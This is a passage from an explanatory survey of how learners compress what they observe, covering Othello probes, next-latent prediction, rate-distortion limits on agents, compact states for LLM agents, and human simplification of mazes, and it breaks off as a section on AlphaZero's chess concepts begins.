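In one process, an ideal observer who saw everything needed 8 dimensions to make predictions. Hiding one agent's actions raised that to about 22, because the observer could no longer represent its beliefs about the two agents separately. A learner that discards observations early may therefore need to keep track of more.

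### Readable features that do not guide learning

A network can contain a feature that a probe reads perfectly and still make little use of it when learning something new. Suppose its activations contain two features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and that a is ten times as strong. In the few examples available for a new task, a and b happen to agree, and the label equals both. The network predicts the label as

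w₁ × 10a + w₂ × b

Many pairs of weights fit the examples. If it starts from zero, gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the smallest pair, w₁ = 10/101 and w₂ = 1/101. Feature a contributes 100/101 of the prediction and b contributes 1/101. When the two features disagree in a new case, the prediction follows a, although a probe trained to read b would still do so without error.

Both sets of Othello results can therefore be correct. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network represents the board and uses it for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested how networks generalise from a hundred new labels that could be consistent with many features. Their networks might represent the board and still generalise from other features, such as the order of the moves or which squares are playable.

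Random labels also make the test of distinguishing state unusually demanding. A network that represented all 64 squares perfectly might still give nearly identical boards the same label because their activations are similar, which would lower its score. This would not explain the low scores for respecting state, since a network that relied only on the board would give the same label to two move sequences that led to the same board.

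Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, looked at where in a transformer the coarser grouping appears. They trained small transformers on random walks that crossed a grid and had to end at a given point after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles gave three positions the same odds for the next step but different odds for later steps.

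The first attention layer, where the network combines information from earlier steps, kept these positions apart. To test how much of the layer's activity reflected position, the researchers reversed the usual probe and predicted the activations from three numbers that describe position and time. The R² was between 0.86 and 0.99, so these numbers explained most of the variance in the activations. Later layers turned this shared map into next-step probabilities for each task. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but mixed the map with other information.

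This could plausibly explain the coarse grouping in Vafa's networks, since fine-tuning may rely heavily on the later layers. It cannot fully explain the Othello result, because Nanda's probe still recovered the board with 99.5% accuracy from the deepest activations tested. For Othello, the relative strength of the features may matter more than whether the activations still encode the board.

### Training for compact states

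Another approach changes what the network has to predict. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, kept the usual next-token loss and added a second network that predicts the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. The method, called NextLat, resembles joint-embedding prediction, but the next-token loss prevents the hidden state from becoming trivial.

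If the predictions of the next token and the next hidden state are both perfect, the current hidden state must contain everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. It gives the odds for the next token, that token and the current state give the next state, and the same steps repeat until the sequence ends. The state therefore leaves out nothing useful for prediction, but it need not be compact, because a state that stored the entire history would also meet both conditions.

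Compactness therefore has to be measured. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan and compared NextLat with ordinary next-token training and with a method that predicts several tokens at once:

| Measure | Next token | Several tokens | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of points | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
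| Valid routes despite frequent forced detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

The measure in the fourth row is close to Vafa's score for respecting state, and NextLat improved it only modestly. The largest change was in effective rank, which fell by two thirds. Predicting several tokens achieved most of that reduction and handled detours as well as NextLat did, but it didn't make the network much more consistent about routes that end in the same place. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned which pasts to treat as the same.

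NextLat helped more with planning. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% with ordinary training to 54.8% when the network predicted one hidden state ahead, and to 58.7% when it predicted eight. Training the network to predict eight extra tokens instead gave 57.3%. The benefit on ordinary text was small. The better version of NextLat raised the average score of language models with 1.3 billion parameters on a set of standard tests from 58.82% to 59.21%, but made them slightly worse at predicting the next token.

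### Whether people draw the same distinctions

None of these studies had human participants, but the researchers probed for states that people already have names for, such as a board position, a street intersection or a force. The probes could confirm that a network represented a familiar concept but were not designed to discover unfamiliar ones.

The Othello networks draw the same distinctions between boards as people do, but encode the discs differently. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, note that most people picture black and white discs, whereas "mine" and "yours" suit a network that predicts both players' moves in turn. Linear probes for black and white reached only about 75% accuracy. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, just as the bit machine's third bit depends on both coin flips, and no linear classifier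 can compute that combination from the two features alone. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so both define the same partition of boards.

Grouping boards by their legal next moves is less natural, because a player choosing a move would also care about discs that affect who wins but not whether the move is legal. The player with more discs at the end of an Othello game wins, but training a network only on legal moves does not directly reward it for counting discs.

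A model can predict planetary orbits perfectly and still leave out a distinction people make. Astronomers distinguish a heavy planet from a light one on the same orbit, partly because a planet's mass affects how a moon or a passing spacecraft moves. The simulated solar systems had no moons or spacecraft, so predicting their future never required knowing a planet's mass.

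## Agents with a fixed budget of memory or information

Bisimulation and the other exact equivalences identify distinctions that a learner can drop without losing any value. A learner with too little memory must also drop some that affect its reward. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, describes this as a trade-off between the rate, which is how much information the learner keeps about its situation, and the distortion, which is what it loses by leaving the rest out. The same trade-off may help explain how people simplify a maze before planning a route, and how languages group things under words.

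If X is the situation and Z is a compressed description of it, the problem is to

minimise I(X; Z), subject to: expected loss from using Z in place of X ≤ D

where I is mutual information and D is the largest average loss the learner will accept. The smallest amount of information that meets this condition is written R(D). One can also fix the amount of information and minimise the loss, which traces out the same curve from the other side. Z may be partly random, so it need not be a strict partition.

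### One bit for two features

Suppose that before each delivery the robot learns which of two desks the parcel goes to, and which of two trays on that desk. Independent fair coin flips decide the desk and the tray. The penalty is 10 for the wrong desk and 1 for the wrong tray. The robot has one bit of memory per delivery.

If it has to store each delivery separately, it should store the desk and guess the tray, for an average loss of 0.5. It can do better by storing many deliveries together. For example, a robot with a single bit of memory for three coin flips could store one flip and guess the other two, which gives an error rate of 33%. If it instead stores whichever result came up more often and uses that as its answer for all three, the error rate falls to 25%. Longer blocks do better still. In the limit, remembering a fair coin flip with error rate p takes

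1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Perfect recall takes one bit, and an error rate of 50% takes none.

Let p be the error rate for the desk and q the error rate for the tray. The robot has to minimise 10p + q, and the budget requires (1 − h(p)) + (1 − h(q)) = 1. At the best split, a little more memory must reduce the loss equally whichever feature it goes to. Lowering p by a tiny amount takes log₂((1 − p)/p) times that amount in bits, so the saving per bit is 10/log₂((1 − p)/p) for the desk and 1/log₂((1 − q)/q) for the tray. Setting these equal gives

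(1 − p)/p = ((1 − q)/q)¹⁰

Together with the budget, this gives q ≈ 0.372 and p ≈ 0.0053. As a check, (0.628/0.372)¹⁰ ≈ 188, and 1/(1 + 188) ≈ 0.0053. The desk gets 1 − h(0.0053) ≈ 0.95 bit and the tray gets 1 − h(0.372) ≈ 0.05 bit.

| Use of the one bit | Wrong desk | Wrong tray | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the tray | 50% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Half on each | 11% | 11% | 1.21 |
| All on the desk | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
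| Best split | 0.5% | 37% | 0.43 |

Two bits of memory would be enough to remember everything. With only one bit, the agent loses 0.95 bit of information about the tray and 0.05 bit about the desk. It loses some information about the desk because eliminating the last few errors there takes a disproportionate amount of memory. Accepting a 0.5% error rate for the desk frees enough memory to cut the tray's error rate from 50% to 37%.

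This calculation depends only on the average penalty. If the wrong tray usually carried no penalty but carried one of 100 on one delivery in a hundred, and the robot couldn't tell in advance which delivery, the tray would still get 0.05 bit.

The robot keeps a little information about the tray because no single choice of tray is fairly good in both cases. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) studies an agent that has such a choice. The agent faces two equally likely tasks. Each task has a specialised action that earns a reward of 1 in that task and 0 in the other, and a third action earns 0.7 in both. The agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for each bit of information that its action carries about the task.

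When the penalty for using information is small, the agent picks the right specialised action for each task. As the penalty rises, the agent makes more mistakes, and at a little under 0.4 per bit it switches abruptly to the compromise action for every task. Just before the switch, it still chooses correctly about 86% of the time. A small change in the penalty can therefore remove a distinction completely. Genewein and Braun argue that abstraction is a consequence of limited capacity, and that an agent doesn't need extra computation to achieve it.

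### Learning a simplified environment

An agent that is new to its environment must also decide what is worth finding out. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) starts from a standard method called posterior sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It draws one environment at random from this distribution, follows the best policy for that environment for one episode, and updates the distribution based on what happened.

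Posterior sampling keeps exploring until it has learned everything, however little reward that knowledge adds. In one example, the world consists of many problems, and each action affects all of them at once. The first problem gives a reward of at most 1 per step, the second at most 1/2, and the thousandth at most 1/1,000. A sensible agent would learn the first few and ignore the rest, but posterior sampling has no way to do this.

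To measure what a simplification loses, Arumugam and Van Roy use the value updates from the theory of value equivalence:

distortion = the largest value of (update in the true environment − update in the simplified one)²

The maximum is over all states and over a chosen set of policies and value functions. Zero distortion means exact value equivalence. Unlike in the robot's problem, a rare state counts as much as a common one, because the formula uses the worst state instead of an average.

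Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Find the compression that keeps the least information about the true environment while holding the expected distortion to at most D.
2. Draw an environment from the current beliefs and compress it.
3. Follow the best policy for the compressed environment.
4. Update the beliefs about the true environment.

As D grows, the agent stops learning about the small problems that pay least.

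Regret is the total reward an agent loses, compared with an optimal policy, while it learns. For K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

expected regret ≤ √(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2KH√D

Γ is a cap on the information ratio, which is the squared expected regret in an episode divided by the information the agent gains in it. An episode that yields I units of information therefore adds at most √(Γ × I) to the regret, measured against the simplified environment. For a given total amount of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when every episode yields the same amount. The first term follows because that total is at most R(D). The other term is the lasting penalty for aiming at a simplified environment, which is at most 2H√D per episode.

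The bound can also start from a memory limit. If the agent can acquire and retain only R units of information, and D(R) is the smallest distortion possible with that much, then

expected regret ≤ √(Γ × K × R) + 2KH√D(R)

An illustration with invented numbers shows when simplifying is worthwhile. Suppose H is 10, Γ is 100, an exact model requires 400 units of information, and a model with a distortion of 0.0001 requires only 40. The bounds on average regret per episode are then:

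| Episodes | Exact model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 400,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The simplified target has the better guarantee until the agent has had hundreds of thousands of episodes. After that, the permanent loss of 0.2 per episode adds up to more than the agent saved by learning less.

Arumugam and Van Roy assume without proof that the cap Γ exists, and they leave open how to carry out the compression in large environments. But they show that the choice of loss affects the regret bound. For a small environment with S states, the bound grows in proportion to S under exact value equivalence, but only with the square root of S if the agent just has to preserve the optimal action values, as on the second-finest rung of the ladder.

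### Starting coarse and refining

Value-equivalent sampling needs a tolerance or a memory limit in advance. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, lets the level of detail change during learning, using this bound:

error in the values ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error measures how different the merged situations are, using a distance like the bisimulation metric. If the learning error is 5 and the abstraction error is 1, more practice could reduce their sum from 6 to 1. If the learning error is only 0.1, even perfect practice would reduce the sum only from 1.1 to 1. The agent should begin with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

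The method compresses actions as well as states. Rosas measures distances between state-action pairs instead of comparing actions by label, so steering left in one bend can count as the same move as steering right in another.

The table gives the share of state-action detail that each method kept on three small tasks. An abstraction that keeps I bits about which state-action pair the agent is in counts as 2ᴵ groups, and its share is 2ᴵ divided by the number of pairs. Exact matching is bisimulation extended to allow for relabelled actions. The adaptive figures are for the first abstraction that produced an optimal policy, and that abstraction's share is the product of the last two columns.

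| Task | Bisimulation | Exact matching | Adaptive | State detail | Action detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20.1% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

Bisimulation merged nothing in any of these tasks, while the adaptive method discarded at least two thirds of the detail. The exact methods meet a stricter requirement, since they preserve the value of every action and not just the best policy. The detail the adaptive method discarded also fits the tasks. In Four Rooms, a navigation problem, many positions are alike. In Taxi, picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places, so most of the reduction comes from actions.

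These savings apply only to the description itself, not to the work of finding it. The experiments gave the program the exact rules of each task and computed distances between the task's state-action pairs, which a learner with limited memory could not do. The program also fitted each abstraction to the average distortion, although the bound concerns the worst-case distortion. With n equally weighted states, the worst case can be up to n times the average.

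Another test used a ring of computers in which a machine is more likely to fail when its neighbours are down, and the agent can reboot one machine at a time. With more machines, the agent needed a smaller share of the full detail to perform near-optimally. Rosas then compared the abstractions with features that a person might use to describe the ring. On average over rings of two to seven machines, the abstract states carried 1.20 bits about the patterns among groups of three neighbours, 0.97 bits about how many machines had failed, and 0.82 bits about the longest run of failures. These figures overlap because the patterns largely determine the other two features. They suggest that compression preserved something a system administrator would recognise, but the test could only detect features that a person had listed.

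### What a small memory can tell apart

*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) considers controllers with at most m memory states. The current memory state determines the controller's action, and each observation can move the controller to a different memory state. Two histories of the same length are grouped together if every controller in the chosen family would face the same probabilities for all its observations up to a fixed horizon. Predictive states use a similar test without limiting the controller.

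The original Myhill–Nerode theorem is about machines that read strings of symbols. If one merges all beginnings that no continuation can tell apart, the result is the smallest machine that can do the job, and it is unique. Nixon proves a counterpart for a fixed family of controllers:

- The merged model gives every controller in the family the same observation probabilities as the real environment.
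- No other model based on histories does this with fewer groups.
- Any other model that does it with equally few groups is the same model with different labels.

Adding controllers to the family can split groups but never merge them.

One example is the Tiger problem, a standard test with hidden information. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a growl that comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After the agent opens a door, its observation is random and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door.

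Over four steps there are 31 possible histories, including the empty one. A controller with one memory state and no clock has to repeat the same action. For such controllers, only the number of growls from each side matters, and 11 groups of histories are enough. With two memory states, the number of groups rises to 16.

A one-state controller with a clock can follow a schedule, and this family also needs 16 groups. The order of observations now matters. For example, if the schedule was to open a door and then listen, only the later observation gives information about the tiger. The 16 complete histories form one group only because there is nothing left to observe. Each of the 15 histories shorter than four steps needs its own group, so the smallest abstraction for a limited agent may not be small.

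When histories in a group are only approximately alike, Nixon proves that

error in a controller's value ≤ L × T × ε

T is the number of steps, and ε is the largest distance between the future observations of any two histories in a group. L is the most that expected reward can change per unit of that distance. If the reward depends only on what the agent observes and does, exact merging for controllers with a clock loses no value.

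The bound fails for Tiger because the reward depends on where the tiger is, which the agent never observes directly. Suppose a controller listens once and then opens the left door on its last step. After a growl from the left, its expected reward is 0.85 × (−100) + 0.15 × 10 = −83.5. After a growl from the right, it is −6.5. But the observation that follows has the same random distribution in both cases, so the distance between the two futures is zero for this controller, even though the expected rewards differ by 77.

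Nixon sets L at 110, the full range of rewards in one step, and calls the resulting bound vacuous. With four steps and ε at 0.1, the bound allows an error of 44, more than the agent could earn by opening the safe door four times. Even an L of 110 is too small for the controller in the example, because the distance there is zero and multiplying it by 110 gives zero.

In the experiments, planning with the merged model lost no reward on Tiger at any horizon up to ten steps. This is weak evidence, because the controllers had a clock but only one memory state, so they couldn't react to a growl. Opening a door blindly gives an average reward of −45, so the best schedule was to listen every time. Merging was also slow. At ten steps, finding the best schedule took 0.7 seconds in the original problem and about 26 minutes with the merged model.

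Approximate merging with simpler controllers was more practical. It reduced 257 hidden states to 3 groups in RockSample, where a robot explores a grid for valuable rocks. Planning three steps ahead was 15 times faster, including merging time, and lost no value.

### Compact states for language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model usually rereads its whole history before every action, and the history grows at each step. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* replaces the history with a short state. After each step, a Python program computes the new state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives only this state and its task.

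A second copy of the same model wrote the programs. It revised and combined them over several rounds, after comparing their runs with those of an agent that had the full history. The search favoured programs with a high value of

success rate − 0.0005 × average number of tokens the agent reads

so 100 tokens counted as much as five percentage points of success. To qualify, a program also had to keep at least 90% of the full-history agent's success rate on the training tasks. This is close to a rate-distortion problem with tokens in place of bits.

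The researchers tested one program for each of ten kinds of task. The first six are household chores in the text game ALFWorld, and the others are from ScienceWorld, a text game with science experiments. Success rates are averages over three runs on tasks that the search had not used:

| Task | What the program mainly kept | Tokens saved | Success, full history | Success, compact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
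| Pick and place | target, held object, places searched, phase of the task | 71% | 99% | 96% |
| Look in light | object locations, contents of containers, lamp on or off | 17% | 98% | 100% |
| Clean and place | held object, what is clean, places searched | 53% | 70% | 73% |
| Heat and place | target, required condition, phase | 69% | 78% | 85% |
| Cool and place | target, places searched, phase | 70% | 75% | 73% |
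| Two objects | the last 40 steps | 7% | 92% | 89% |
| Lifespan | living things, their stage of development | 48% | 86% | 92% |
| Forces | the last 40 steps | −5% | 64% | 69% |
| Classification | things, their other names, locations | 57% | 44% | 46% |
| Genetics | plant stages, devices, failed actions | 38% | 69% | 86% |

Over all 254 tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with compact states and 80.2% with the full history, a difference that could easily be chance. It succeeded 71.9% of the time when it saw only its most recent steps, cut to about as many tokens as the compact states, so what it kept mattered as well as how much.

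For two kinds of task, the search found nothing better than a list of recent steps. These tasks may need more memory, or the search may have missed a better program. The average input shrank most on a longer navigation task called BabyAI, falling by 95%, from 3,967 tokens to 218. The program for this task calculated the agent's position by counting its moves and turns, and stored the place where the agent had last seen the target.

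The researchers hid one kind of information at a time to find out which kinds the agent needed. They tested the eight programs that kept more than a list of recent steps. Hiding progress markers, such as the current phase, lowered the success rate by 36 percentage points, and hiding the record of places searched lowered it by 29. In the cleaning task, hiding which objects were already clean lowered the success rate from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept washing the same object until it ran out of steps. Hiding the target made no measurable difference, since the task description already named it.

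The agent's written reasoning was a poor indicator of what it needed. In the household tasks, 23% of its references to the state were to the target, and only 2% were to progress markers.

The programs transferred fairly well to another agent, Qwen-3.5-397B. When it used the household programs unchanged, its success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. However, its success rate on the task of looking at an object in light fell from 95% to 84%.

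The researchers describe the programs as directly inspectable but report no test with human readers. The states are easy to follow, with entries such as the held object and the places searched. Checking the rules that update them would take more effort. Except for the two that list recent steps, the programs run from 165 to 428 lines, and much of that is code for matching patterns in text.

The setup also partly explains why the entries resemble human categories. A language model trained on human writing generated them, and another language model had to interpret them. A search over unlabelled numbers might have kept the same information in a form that no person would recognise.

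## People planning routes through mazes

People are limited learners too. Someone crossing a living room can't think about every object in it, so they might plan around the couch and ignore the bookshelf. Ho, Abel and colleagues proposed in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021; final version in *Nature*, 2022) that people decide what to ignore by weighing how much considering each detail would improve the plan. They call a simplified version of a task a construal, and their theory value-guided construal.

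A construal keeps some of the causes and effects in a task, such as the fact that the couch blocks your way, and leaves out the rest. The person plans as if the omitted ones did not exist, then carries out the plan in the real world, where they do. A construal c is worth

value of representation(c) = value of c's plan in the real task − number of elements in c

This is the same kind of trade-off as in rate-distortion theory, with a count of elements in place of bits.

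### A maze with three obstacles

Suppose the goal is six squares to the right of the start. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, and going around it takes eight moves. Obstacle B is behind the start and obstacle C is in a far corner, so neither affects either route. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and Ho and colleagues discount each successive move by a further factor of 0.99. The total penalty is therefore about 7.7 for eight moves and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for a plan that never reaches the goal.

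Someone who leaves out A will plan to move right from every square in the row. If they follow that plan in the real maze, they will run into A and keep pushing against it forever.

| Obstacles kept | Value of the plan | Cost of the construal | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B or C | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| B and C | −100 | 2 | −102 |
| A | −7.7 | 1 | −8.7 |
| A and B, or A and C | −7.7 | 2 | −9.7 |
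| All three | −7.7 | 3 | −10.7 |

The best construal keeps only A. Leaving out B and C means treating this maze as the same problem as one without them.

The theory allows some randomness in the choice. In the preregistered version, the probability of a construal is proportional to e raised to ten times its value. Adding B to A lowers the value by 1, which makes the construal with both about 22,000 times less likely than A alone. The theory therefore predicts that people will be aware of A and almost entirely unaware of B and C.

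### What people noticed

Ho and colleagues tested the theory on 825 people recruited online. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a fixed cross of walls in the middle and, in the first set, seven movable obstacles of four squares each. In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes. After each one, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Awareness was 0.133 higher on average when the predicted probability of keeping an obstacle was one standard deviation higher.

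People might notice an obstacle only because they steer past it, so in the second experiment the obstacles vanished after the first move. On half the trials, the researchers stopped people after two moves and asked about the obstacles. The theory still predicted people's awareness of the obstacles.

The third experiment used four "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles mattered to the plan but were far from the best route. Half of the participants rated their awareness of the obstacles. The others saw two obstacles in different places and said which one had been in the maze and how confident they were. In the fourth experiment, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record what people looked at while planning.

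The main rivals were two search algorithms that explore promising routes without simplifying the maze first. They notice obstacles only as a side effect. Other rivals predicted awareness from features such as distance to the start, the goal or the route. Ho and colleagues put value-guided construal and ten rival predictors into one statistical model, then removed them one at a time. The table shows how much worse the fit became, measured by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which also penalises extra predictors:

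| Measure | People | Without value-guided construal | Without distance to the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first experiment | 161 | 499 | 1,080 |
| Awareness, planning up front | 162 | 280 | 508 |
| Awareness, stopped after two moves | 162 | 204 | 244 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 78 | 484 | 72 |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 78 | 112 | 6 |
| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 78 | 179 | 0 |
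| Uncovered with the mouse, first mazes | 167 | 292 | 163 |
| Uncovered with the mouse, critical mazes | 179 | 181 | 15 |

In the first three rows, distance to the route mattered more than value-guided construal. This is weaker evidence against value-guided construal than it seems, because obstacles that affect a plan are usually near the route. In the critical mazes, which separate the two explanations, value-guided construal was the most important predictor on every measure.

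The researchers used two further groups to test whether looking or moving alone could explain the recall results. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but only watched for a red dot. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route someone else had planned. After the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the theory's coefficient for recall accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58. The coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039, so looking and moving explain a good part of that result.

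### How people might find a simplification

To find the best construal, Ho and colleagues' program made a plan for every possible set of obstacles. With seven obstacles, there are 2⁷ = 128 sets, so it made 128 plans. The researchers did not intend this search as a description of how people think. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, argue that such a search defeats its purpose, because planning once with every obstacle included would take less work.

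In their alternative, a person starts with almost no obstacles in mind and imagines following a route. Before each imagined step, they check whether an obstacle is in the way. If one is, they add it to the construal and plan again. They gradually forget obstacles they haven't needed for a while. In the three-obstacle maze, this person heads right, discovers A and plans a way around it without considering B or C.

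The two theories agree there, but a fourth obstacle can make their predictions differ. Suppose the detours above and below A are equally long, and obstacle D blocks the upper one. Value-guided construal predicts that people keep D in mind, since someone who ignores it may get stuck. Under the just-in-time theory, someone who happens to try the lower detour first never thinks about D.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and found that their theory was better than value-guided construal at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse. Its correlations were 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two theories predicted recall accuracy almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

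A new experiment distinguished the just-in-time model more clearly from value-guided construal. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would fall into, and then had to recall where an obstacle had been. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but did not affect which bucket it landed in, while others had only about an even chance of being hit but could change the bucket. People remembered the first kind better. Their recall correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. The task involved predicting an outcome instead of choosing a route, so it is less direct evidence about planning, but it suggests that people keep in memory what they encounter while imagining events, whether or not it affects the outcome.

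Attention also shapes what people keep. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the maze datasets and tested another 35 people while tracking their eyes. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours too, even irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore changed the model to average each obstacle's predicted probability with the mean for other obstacles within three squares. For example, if A has a probability of 1 and its only neighbour, B, has a probability of 0, both become 0.5. The changed model fitted all three datasets better than the original model.

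People also finished faster on trials where their awareness differed more from value-guided construal. Nearly everyone solved the mazes, so this is weak evidence about performance, but it is a reason to doubt that the theory's optimum is the most useful simplification for a person.

### Inferring what a driver ignored

If construals affect behaviour, an observer can try to infer the construal from the behaviour. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use the example of a driver who wants to pass the car ahead, with another car in the passing lane and one parked at the roadside. Value-guided construal predicts that the driver will attend to the car ahead and the one in the passing lane, and ignore the parked one.

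Real drivers may also have habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice more than someone from southern California. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias for each kind of object, so that

probability of a construal ∝ e^(value of representation + bias)

The bias is a weight for each kind of object multiplied by the number of such objects in the construal. A negative weight for ice makes the driver more likely to ignore it. Attention-aware inverse planning searches for the weights that make the observed driving most probable, averaging over every construal the driver might have used.

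For example, suppose drivers cross an ice patch 5% of the time if they have noticed it and 90% of the time if they haven't. If a driver has a bias that makes them overlook ice 80% of the time, they cross with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. If they overlook it 10% of the time, the probability is 0.135. Seeing the driver cross therefore favours the stronger bias by more than five to one.

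Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard alternative, infers what the driver wants by assuming they have noticed everything. Under that assumption, a driver who crosses the ice would have to like it or be careless. Banerjee and colleagues tried the method on a simulated driver in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The best reward-based imitation mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

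The new method recovered biases about ice and cones well from 1,000 simulated drivers, but was less accurate for parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, so most attended to parked cars whatever their bias, and their behaviour gave little evidence of that bias.

The researchers then simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real-world driving. Each driver had different biases about how other vehicles were moving and could attend to only one vehicle at a time. The method reliably recovered the biases from 80 short drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. This shows that such biases can be detected from behaviour, but the simulated drivers followed the same theory that the method assumes, and the method has yet to be tested on human drivers.

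### Passing simplifications and lasting concepts

The maze experiments support the idea that people simplify a task according to what matters for it, although the ball experiment casts doubt on value as the direct cause. These experiments did not test whether lasting concepts such as obstacle, door and car come from the same process.

Ho and colleagues gave their model the obstacles as ready-made units. Each obstacle covered four squares, and the model had to keep or drop all four together, even though a planner might need to remember only the one in its way. The model could not have learned that four adjoining squares make one object. The researchers leave to future work how people acquire objects and their parts.

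Two other studies come closer. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) tested groups of 377 and 294 people on tasks that allowed different kinds of simplification. A model in which people avoid both complicated representations and switching between representations explained their choices, mistakes and reaction times. People can therefore keep using a simplification after they move on from the task it suited. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), volunteers learned new rules about simple visual features while a scanner recorded their brain activity. As they learned, high-value abstract representations increasingly guided their choices. This is evidence that value can shape a newly learned abstraction, but a rule learned in a laboratory is very different from an everyday concept like door.

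### Leaving out what matters

When people simplify a task, they may leave out something they care about. Under value-guided construal, a detail matters only if it affects success at the current task. If the parked car in the passing example belongs to a friend who has broken down, the driver may care a great deal about it, but the theory predicts that the driver will leave it out because it has no bearing on how to pass.

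People can also miss things that affect the task. Ho and colleagues' program evaluated every obstacle before dropping any, but people cannot weigh details they have not noticed. Simons and Schlosser (2017), in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, asked 100 police trainees and 75 experienced officers to approach a car whose driver had run a stop sign. A gun lay in full view on the dashboard, and 58% of the trainees and 33% of the officers missed it.

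Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, describe a similar result in which 33 of 50 radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. Hults and colleagues caution that such errors can have several causes. In driving simulator experiments reported in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, drivers pulling out at a junction failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13–18% of occasions. Their eye movements were much the same whether or not they reported it, so some may have seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it.

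None of these studies tested value-guided construal, but they show why the things people notice during a task are a poor guide to what they care about. An observer who judged the officers only by what they noticed would wrongly conclude that a third of them did not care whether a driver had a gun.

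## Chess networks and human chess concepts

The maze experiments left open whether people's lasting concepts come from what a task rewards, and chess allows a partial test. Players have named many features of a position, such as a passed pawn, a fork or an exposed king. AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so if its network contains the players' concepts, it did not copy them from people.

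### What winning requires

The only reward in chess is the result. With perfect play on both sides, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an ideal player needs to know only which of the three it is and a best move. It doesn't need to consider king safety or count the pieces.

No human or program can calculate that far from most positions, so they have to estimate the result. A player who is a rook ahead usually wins, so counting pieces is a good shortcut. Value-based theories therefore predict that a limited network will keep a feature while it helps to estimate the result or choose a move, and may drop it once the estimate is made. They also predict that the network's features will overlap a good deal with human concepts, since people developed those concepts to make the same estimates.

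AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 layers and then, like MuZero's prediction network, outputs an estimate of the game's result and a probability for each move.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

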